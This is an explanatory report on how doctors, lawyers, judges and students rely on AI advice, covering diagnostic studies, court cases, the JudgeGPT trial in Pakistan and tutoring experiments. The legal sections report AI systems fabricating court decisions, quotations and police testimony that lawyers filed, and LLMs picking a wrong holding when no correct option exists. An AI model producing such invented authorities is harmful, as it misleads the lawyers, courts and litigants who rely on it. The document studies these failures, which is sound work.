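The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the patient has the condition than when the patient doesn't. A perfect reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and count only what the AI added to what she had already seen. Suppose the radiologist in the example gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) and her own reading full weight (d = 1). She multiplies her odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, so they rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. Although she gives the AI less weight than her own reading, she still moves too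 far towards its prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists only underweighted the AI's predictions, the AI would help them less than it could but would never do harm. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, once in their own reading and again in the AI's prediction. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their diagnoses worse on X-rays where it only repeats what they have seen.

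The radiologists were more accurate when they could read a patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not have. But they combined their own knowledge with the AI's predictions so poorly that, by the researchers' calculations, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

### Keeping a wrong answer

The clearest count of how often experts reject correct AI advice comes from *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists looked for cancerous or precancerous tissue in 96 videos, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In nearly 16% of decisions, they disregarded a correct AI indication and got the answer wrong.

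That percentage understates how often they rejected good advice, because it includes all the decisions where the examiner and the AI agreed from the start. The study's counts can be regrouped by who was right at first:

| Examiner's answer without AI | AI | Decisions | Examiner changed answer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 (36%) |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 20 (29%) |
| Right | Right | 640 | 11 (2%) |
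| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 (6%) |

The AI was right in 240 of the 310 cases where it disagreed with an examiner. The examiners' final answers were right in only 136 of the 310, compared with 240 if they had always followed the AI. They were only slightly more willing to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. Across all the videos, their accuracy rose from 69% to 74% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time.

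Roser and colleagues suggest that experts were especially reluctant to trust the AI. The experts were more confident than the non-expert examiners, with or without AI and whether the AI was right or wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, experts switched 28% of the time, compared with 38% for non-experts. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, experts kept their answer 72% of the time, about the same as non-experts (71%).

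But there were only four experts, and the difference between 28% and 38% could be due to chance. Roser and colleagues emphasise another finding, which is statistically significant but based on even fewer decisions. In five cases, an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer even though the AI supported the right one. The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion, but the experts could also have had second thoughts after watching a difficult video again. In interviews, examiners often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, beyond that it "did not feel right".

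The same shortfall appears well beyond endoscopy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The difference was modest (a standardised difference of −0.23) and came from decision tasks; people working with AI did better on tasks that involved creating content. Combinations tended to beat the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

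People with AI still generally did better than people without it. The "better of the two" is a demanding standard, because researchers can identify it after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose in advance. Most of the experiments also predate the widespread use of LLMs.

### The gap in 2026

AI systems have improved a great deal since these studies, so a doctor who ignores one may now miss more correct diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. On very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

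If a doctor and the AI judged the same 100 hard cases, the doctor could at most be right on all 17 that the AI got wrong. They would then both be right on 19 cases, and only the AI would be right on the other 64. So when only one of them was right, it would be the AI at least 79% of the time (64 of 81). A doctor who couldn't tell when the AI was wrong would do far better to follow it on cases like these.

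Patients seen in person differ from these cases in ways that could favour the doctor. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another AI, which has the full case file, answers in clear clinical language. If a test isn't in the file, this AI makes up a plausible result. A third AI marks the diagnosis.

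A real patient may misunderstand a question, contradict herself or leave out a symptom, as Bean and colleagues' participants often did. A doctor can also see that someone looks much sicker than their test results suggest. If the AI doesn't get this information, its accuracy on cases where it had everything it asked for doesn't settle whether to believe it or the doctor.

The journal's cases are also unusual because doctors chose them for being hard to diagnose. An AI that is very good at spotting rare diseases might suggest them too often for patients with ordinary ones. The emergency results make this less of a worry, but even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a better outcome for the patient. A doctor still has to decide whether confirming an unlikely disease is worth a risky biopsy, and the patient may not want one.

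The physicians in the comparison also worked alone. In a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases*, Sizov (2026) notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and the study didn't test them. A family doctor would normally refer such a patient. The 83% is therefore good evidence that she should take the AI's suggestion seriously, but weaker evidence that she should prefer it to a specialist's.

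Microsoft plans to test the system with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will talk to it while receiving their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. If the researchers also follow the patients long enough to establish whether the AI or the doctor was right, they could measure how often a doctor's objection to the AI is justified.

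### What colleagues think

Doctors may have a reason other than accuracy to reject good AI advice. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to judge a fictional physician who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in every version, but some clinicians read that the physician had relied mainly on generative AI to make the decision, some read that she had used it to verify her decision, and others read nothing about AI.

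Clinicians given a story about a physician rated her clinical skill 5.93 out of 7 when the story didn't mention AI, 4.99 when she used AI to verify her decision and 3.79 when she relied on it. Yet they rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, at 4.30 out of 7. A doctor who depends on colleagues for referrals could therefore lose some of them by using a tool that those colleagues consider helpful.

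The penalty may not be specific to AI. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people who asked for advice seemed less competent, but none of their own stories had the physician consult a colleague or a textbook, so they couldn't test whether using AI is judged more harshly. The penalty may also have shrunk since they collected the answers in August and September 2024, because most US physicians now use AI at work.

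Concern about reputation could lead a doctor to avoid AI, overrule it to show independence, or follow it without saying so. The experiment can't show which, because it measured only what clinicians thought of someone else. Reputation probably explains little of what Agarwal and colleagues found, since their radiologists worked remotely on old cases with no coworkers to judge them.

### Whether the same person makes both mistakes

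The examiners in the Barrett's study kept 154 wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up 20 right ones when it was wrong. Some examiners may have rarely followed the AI while others nearly always did, or each examiner may have made both mistakes. The published counts combine everyone's decisions, so we can't tell which happened. On average, each examiner was right and the AI wrong in only about three cases.

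Some overlap is almost inevitable, because anyone who can't perfectly tell good advice from bad will sometimes reject good advice and accept bad. It would be more revealing if the same person leaned one way on some types of case and the other way on others. For example, a radiologist might dismiss an AI too readily on chest X-rays, which she has read for twenty years, and believe it too readily about drug interactions.

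To find out, researchers could have each doctor judge many cases, half of them in her specialty, first alone and then with an AI. They should also repeat some cases without AI advice to measure how often doctors change their minds anyway. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray and found no sign that predictions from earlier sessions still influenced the radiologists.

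The researchers would then calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two rates for each doctor, inside and outside her specialty. A doctor who seldom switched to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, would be under-relying on it. A doctor who rejected good advice in her specialty and accepted bad advice outside it would be under-relying on the AI in her specialty and over-relying on it elsewhere.

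Such an experiment would be a lot of work for the doctors. With 40 cases of each kind, a switching rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In the Barrett's study, the examiner was right and the AI wrong in 7% of decisions, so each doctor would have to judge nearly 600 cases to see 40 such cases, and twice as many to cover both fields. Including a higher share of AI errors would shorten the task but could make the doctors warier than usual.

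## Lawyers and judges: whether duties and penalties make people check AI

A judge can fine or suspend a lawyer, or end a client's case, over a fabricated citation, whereas most of the doctors in these experiments lost nothing by following a wrong suggestion or rejecting a right one. If accountability makes people check AI anywhere, it should do so in court.

Lawyers who get into trouble over AI have broken a long-standing rule that holds them responsible for the accuracy of a filing however they produced it, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

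### Fabricated citations since 2023

The best-known case, which Charlotin describes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, is *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers for a client suing an airline in New York over a personal injury used ChatGPT for legal research, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

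The fine did not end the problem. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide in which a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fabricated citations. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), he had found 149 such decisions by 9 June 2025 and 690 by 16 December. His page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on the page as of 10 October.

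Some of this growth comes from older decisions that Charlotin found later. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports 2,203 decisions as of 19 October, with 1,264 from 2026 and the other 939 from earlier years. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) gives the entire count in January as 719, so Charlotin must have added at least 220 older decisions since then. Even so, courts produced more of these decisions in less than ten months of 2026 than in all earlier years together.

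Judges may also have become better at spotting fabrications. eDiscovery Today doubts this explains the rise, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges check the filings in front of them and have little reason to reopen old ones, so better detection would mostly raise the recent figures.

### Why the count is not a rate

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court noticed a fabrication and wrote about it. He says he doesn't track all fake citations. The database omits fabrications that nobody notices and those that a lawyer corrects before the judge comments on them.

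The database also can't show how often lawyers who use AI fail to check it, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with AI. Social Science Space points out that 719 cases are very few compared with all the litigation in the United States, but most of that litigation provides no evidence about whether lawyers check AI.

If we don't know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, a rising count of filings with fabricated citations could hide an improvement. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings in one year and leave fabricated citations in 5% of them, then use it for 100,000 filings the next year and leave them in 1%. The number of bad filings doubles from 500 to 1,000, although each filing prepared with AI is one-fifth as likely to contain a fabrication.

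So the database can't confirm or refute the claim, made in a Fortune commentary (2025), that the known cases are outliers and most lawyers check what AI gives them. To find out, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings each year, look up every citation and ask the lawyers whether they had used AI.

AI systems still produce false citations, and their error rates have not fallen steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users. They counted a citation as false if it matched no real case or belonged to a case with a different name. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

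These percentages apply to each citation, and a brief contains many. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from the 2024 model would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation. With ten from GPT-5.1, the chance would be about 49%.

A low error rate can also discourage checking. A lawyer who looked up 50 citations from the 2024 model would have had a better than even chance of finding no errors, and she might well decide that the next 50 weren't worth the time to check.

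Looking up a case shows only that it exists. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir reports, someone cited a real case for a point it does not support, an error a lawyer has to read the decision to catch.

Demir's own experiment suggests how such errors arise. Six LLMs read passages from US court opinions and answered questions about what the court had cited a particular case for. In 1,670 of the questions, none of the holdings offered was right, and the models could answer "none of these". They still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worst. All the models that could reason step by step ran on low reasoning settings. Similarly, if a lawyer asks an LLM for a supporting case and none exists, it may give her the closest one it can find.

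### Lawyers and people without one

Many of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI found 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

The difference is even larger in Canada. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 that flagged non-existent cases, and people representing themselves had submitted them in 87 (78%). There were seven such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of the 111. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator, has a commercial interest in the problem because he is building a tool for checking citations, but anyone can look up the decisions he counted.

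People without lawyers are a poor test of whether accountability works. Like many people who ask a chatbot for legal advice, they may not know that it can invent a case, and they often can't afford the databases that would show the case doesn't exist. Ontario now requires parties to certify that the cases they cite are authentic, but Macintosh Zheng argues that a person who believes the cases are real will sign in good faith.

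The 587 lawyer entries are a better test, and their number has also risen quickly. Vaquill AI counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. By 2025 any lawyer who followed legal news could have read about *Mata*, so publicity and the threat of a fine were not enough to make every lawyer check. The figures don't show how many lawyers checked because of the publicity or the threat.

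Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the law firms in 114 of the US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Large firms may be better at catching fabrications because a second lawyer or a librarian checks the draft. But Pfefferkorn did not compare these shares with the share of litigation that small firms handle, so the data don't show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file a fabrication.

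### What the lawyers told the court

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects the explanations lawyers gave judges in dozens of cases. Most often, they blamed an assistant. A Florida lawyer working unpaid on an appeal hired a freelance paralegal, read her draft and filed it without looking at the cases it cited. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief did much the same. Others mentioned illness, computer trouble or, in one case, the death of a husband.

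Several said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases. A Louisiana lawyer did try to verify her citations, but she used a research product with built-in AI, which she thought was an ordinary legal database.

These people were trying to avoid punishment, so they had a strong reason to give the most forgivable explanation. But lack of time is plausible, and Liu and colleagues also cite cases in which lawyers said it was why they hadn't checked.

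If the stories about assistants are true, many of these lawyers deferred to a colleague who had deferred to AI. Critics of the Pakistani trial of physicians similarly argued that people also accept wrong information from other people. A warning about chatbots does little for a lawyer who doesn't know that one wrote her draft. One Texas lawyer responded by requiring his staff to print out every case they cite, with the relevant passage highlighted, which would catch a fabrication whether it came from a chatbot or a careless clerk.

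### Whether the penalties are large enough

Most of the lawyers in the database did not pay much. Of the 587 US entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of more than a dollar. The median sum was $3,000, counting orders to pay the other side's costs.

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs two hours to check the citations in a brief. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the brief contains a fabrication and that a judge will notice it, a $3,000 fine costs her $150 on average. Checking costs her $600, so she would file the brief unchecked if money were all that mattered.

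She could also lose clients or her right to practise, and some courts have become much harsher. In June 2026 a US appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that another judge removed the lawyers on both sides because both had used AI to argue. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT had also invented police testimony in a murder appeal.

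Penalties also depend on how lawyers respond once someone notices an error. When a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, it wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Such leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record quickly, which matters to the other side. But it also weakens the incentive to check in the first place, because a lawyer can expect a lighter penalty if she apologises.

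Regulators are making the duty to check more explicit. Demir notes that California's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed a similar rule for anyone who signs a filing. These rules may help lawyers who didn't know that AI invents cases, but they would do less for a lawyer who already knew she should check and ran out of time.

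### Judges who use AI

Judges depend on AI too, and they face fewer penalties than lawyers. A party who thinks a judge relied on a false citation can usually only appeal or ask for a correction.

In December 2025, a team led from Northwestern University asked a random sample of 502 US federal judges about their use of AI, and 112 replied (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*). Of those, 38.4% had never used an AI tool in their work as a judge, and only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

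The low response rate makes these figures uncertain. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply used AI, the share of the whole sample using it would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to reply, and others may not have replied because they didn't want to admit using it.

People can also use AI without deferring to it. The judges' most common use was legal research, which 30% reported. If they read the cases that the AI found, they were using it as a search tool, but nobody asked the judges how often they read them.

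They used AI products built into established legal databases more often than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. This seems prudent, but it could give them false confidence, as happened with the Louisiana lawyer. Demir cites an earlier evaluation in which tools of this kind gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of queries. A federal appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher.

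Some judges have made the same kinds of mistakes that courts punish lawyers for. According to The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows*, two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help prepare orders that contained errors. As in many of the lawyers' cases, the person who signed had not used the AI. About a quarter of the judges in the Northwestern survey had no official policy on AI use in their chambers, and 45.5% said that court administrators had not offered them training.

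### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

The largest experiment on judges took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, with the country's judicial academy. When a judge asked a question, JudgeGPT searched about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and laws, passed the ten most relevant extracts to the model and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open.

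The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group was trained on JudgeGPT through six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments, and its judges were repeatedly told to check the chatbot's answers against the sources. The other two groups took a general course on law and technology. The table gives estimated logins and prompts per judge, compared with the group that had no access to JudgeGPT.

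| Group | Judges | Logins | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training on how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general training | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General training only | 182 | none | none |

The groups are so unequal because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to receive the tool and the training.

Districts resolved more cases if more of their judges had both AI access and the targeted training. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges had received both in March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this led the district to resolve 1,848 more cases that year, or 6.3% of the average.

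This estimate is less certain than the figures on use because the court records cover whole districts, not individual judges. If all the extra cases came from the fifth of judges who had the training, and those judges would otherwise have resolved an average number, each must have resolved about 32% more. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a chatbot they opened fewer than 60 times in 40 weeks. The trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, or courts in those districts may have sped up for other reasons.

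Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for staffing and for lasting differences between districts, and found no sign that the more exposed districts were already improving faster before the training. But judges volunteered for the programme, so districts with many participants might have been keener on other reforms too. The court records also covered only one year after the training began.

The faster work did not lead to more appeals. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, a change too small to rule out chance. These were appeals within the trial courts. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet observe whether higher courts reversed more of the decisions, because that can take several years in Pakistan. The appeal rate is also a poor measure of mistakes that the parties never notice.

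Mehmood and colleagues also assessed the quality of judges' written opinions. They collected about 4,000 from participating judges and had an LLM compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the programme. The LLM rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, compared with 42% for those without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample of the opinions without knowing which was which agreed with the LLM's choice 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). This is some evidence that the LLM was not simply favouring prose that an LLM had helped to write.

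In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain a point of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to say and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the judicial work, such as suggesting the right decision or writing an order with little guidance.

Targeted training shifted judges away from asking AI open legal questions, where an invented answer is most likely and hardest to check, and towards using it to summarise and improve text. This suggests that people can learn which tasks to give an AI. But these judges also sent more than eight times as many prompts as judges who took the general course. They therefore asked more open questions in total, unless such questions made up a share of their prompts almost nine-tenths smaller than in the general-course group.

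The trial is much better evidence that a chatbot can help an overworked court than that judges check its answers. The researchers planted no errors and did not record whether judges opened the footnotes, so the trial does not show how often judges accepted a wrong answer.

### Why a judge might reject a score and accept a draft

Judges had statistical advice long before chatbots. Many American courts give them a risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The formulas behind the scores mostly use a few facts, such as age and criminal record. Judges can consider the score when setting bail or a sentence but don't have to follow it.

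Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these scores and found that the scores have had at most a modest effect on decisions. In the first randomised trial in a real court, judges who saw a score's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. But they did not wrongly release or wrongly detain people at significantly different rates from judges who saw no score. As with doctors who agree with an AI, many of the judges who followed the recommendation would presumably have made the same decision without it.

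Other studies also found that judges often overrode the scores. In one, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were gradually deferring to them more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

It's less clear whether the judges were wrong to resist. In published tests, the scores used before trial rated a defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court as riskier than one who did neither 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores that weak leave plenty of room for a judge to do better. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm by considering details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which are not a particularly good sign that someone will cause trouble.

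Better algorithms might deserve more influence. In a simulation using past bail decisions, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges who ignored that model would have made serious mistakes, but the courts were not using it.

Judges have taken to JudgeGPT far more readily than this history suggests. One explanation is that judges see a score and a draft at different points in their work. A judge who sees "high risk" has usually met the defendant and heard both lawyers, so she can tell at once when the score contradicts her view. She can ignore the score without effort, and she may also feel that deciding whether someone goes to jail is the part of the job she can't hand over.

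A judge can defer to an AI draft even when it agrees with her decision. Suppose she has decided to give a burglar two years and asks an AI to write up the reasons. The draft supports the two-year sentence but leaves out the defendant's care for his disabled mother and describes an earlier ruling as stricter than it was. She has no wording of her own to compare it with, and if she rejects it, she has to write the opinion herself. She may sign it, sincerely believing that the decision was all hers.

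A draft can also be easier to check than a score. The judge knows the case file and can see that the draft leaves out the mother, but she can't easily see why a formula rated a defendant as high risk. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much time she has.

No study has directly compared the two kinds of advice, and the existing studies differ in more than the form of the advice. Risk scores come from simple formulas, while JudgeGPT used a far more capable system and came with training. Research on risk scores measured whether they changed judges' decisions, while research on JudgeGPT measured whether it made judges faster. A fairer test would give judges the same AI recommendation either as a number or as a finished opinion, make some of the recommendations wrong, and count how many errors judges missed with each form.

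### What the public accepts

Courts depend on people seeing their decisions as fair, which could give judges another reason to check AI carefully. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 7,651 participants, on how people react to AI in legal decisions. The experiments described sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

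Participants considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, the difference disappeared overall but only shrank among Black liberals. In medicine, Reis and colleagues found that people still rated AI lower when a physician was involved, but their study measured reliability and empathy rather than fairness.

NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* compared thorough and brief reviews by a judge and found little difference, as even minimal scrutiny closed the fairness gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

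The participants judged descriptions of other people's cases. A defendant might be much less forgiving if he learned that the judge had spent two minutes checking the algorithm's recommendation before sending him to prison. But court orders don't normally state how long the judge spent checking, so he might never find out.

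## Students and teachers: whether relying on AI weakens judgment

A student learning algebra may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's answer is right, whereas a lawyer who files a fabricated citation knows how to look up a case, even if she didn't. If the student copies the answer instead of working it out, she may never learn enough to judge it. Deferring to AI at school could therefore make people worse at judging AI later, even if it gets them better marks in the meantime.

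### The trial in Turkey

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method in detail. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

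The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups, which differed only in the help they had during practice. The control group had a textbook and course notes. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chat window running on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The third had "GPT Tutor", which looked the same but had hidden instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

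| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI. In relative terms, which people usually quote, practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor, while exam scores fell by 17% with GPT Base. The drop in exam scores was 5.4 percentage points in absolute terms, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 points.

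Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others. Those who used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results, but it had not.

GPT Base seems to have done harm by sparing students the work rather than by teaching them wrong methods. When students messaged it, they most often just asked for the answer. GPT-4 got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, but when Bastani and colleagues compared problems, they found no sign that its faulty reasoning on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. They did find a weak sign that its arithmetic errors lowered scores.

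Students also seem to have copied wrong answers. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT Base raised scores by about 36 points on practice problems where GPT-4 was always right. On problems where GPT-4's reasoning was always wrong, the estimates imply that students scored about 9 points lower than they would have with only their books.

GPT Tutor gave students no answer to copy. It asked them to show what they had done and where they were stuck, then gave a hint about the next step. Students sent it more messages than they sent GPT Base, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or tried the problem themselves. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, so the trial can't fully separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of accurate help. However, the trial found no link between GPT-4's faulty reasoning and the exam results, which suggests that withholding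 answers mattered more.

GPT Tutor avoided this harm, but its students did no better on the exam than the control group, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both chatbots a great success. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but that would also give students more reason to copy its answers.

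### Trials in which AI helped

Other experiments have found that AI improves learning. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-run classroom and another with an AI tutor built for the course. The students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterwards.

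Even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the computer labs allowed AI and provided GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students in those labs scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Students in the AI labs also broke the test rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for about a fifth of the initial gain.

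In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes with an economics textbook. One group had no AI, another could use a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third could use it only after ten minutes of reading. Students with unlimited access scored 0.34 standard deviations (SD) higher than those without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The group that had to wait did not do significantly better than the group without AI, although the researchers had expected it to do best.

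These results may differ from the Turkish trial's partly because students in Turkey had a list of problems that the AI would solve for them. The Berlin students only had to read and understand a text before the test, and the AI could not do that for them.

Students in Contractor and Reyes's study could ask the AI for explanations or have it write their essay. Most AI users had it only help them do the work themselves, mainly by explaining ideas, and they were still ahead of the control group on the test a week later. The 9% who only had it do the work for them turned in much better essays on the day (by 1.5 SD), but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than the control group's. That 9% is probably about seven students, and since they chose to use AI this way, they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

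Randomised comparisons avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered some learners towards using the same AI for help rather than answers. In four of them, these learners scored higher on tests afterwards, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores.

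Students may also be tempted to hand over their homework, since it counts towards a grade and nobody watches them do it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied 153 students on a course with mathematical proofs, about half of whom were given earlier access to an AI chatbot and AI feedback on their homework. While the others had no access, these students scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is much milder than the Turkish result, but the homework marks again overstated what students could do alone.

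### Getting students to use a tutor

Students can't simply defer to an AI tutor that withholds answers, but they may not bother to use it either. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools from 2024 to 2026. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use it in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual lessons, which often included maths software without a chatbot.

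Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy practice without AI, based on other research. Nearly all students tried the tutor, but the typical student contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The students in Turkey used their tutor much more, perhaps because their practice scores counted towards their grades.

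One solution is for the AI to start the conversation. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fencing. After each attempt, some saw only the correct answer, some also read a standard explanation, and some read an extra explanation that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about their own mistake. For the rest, the same model opened a chat and asked questions until they found the answer.

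People corrected 64% of their errors through the chat and later scored 0.24 SD higher on similar problems than those who had read explanations, although the researchers had predicted that the questions would waste time. An explanation of a learner's own mistake was no better than a standard one, and neither was reliably better than seeing the right answer. The chat took nearly twice as long, so extra time on the problems may account for some of the gain. The final test came in the same session, so it didn't measure whether the gain lasted.

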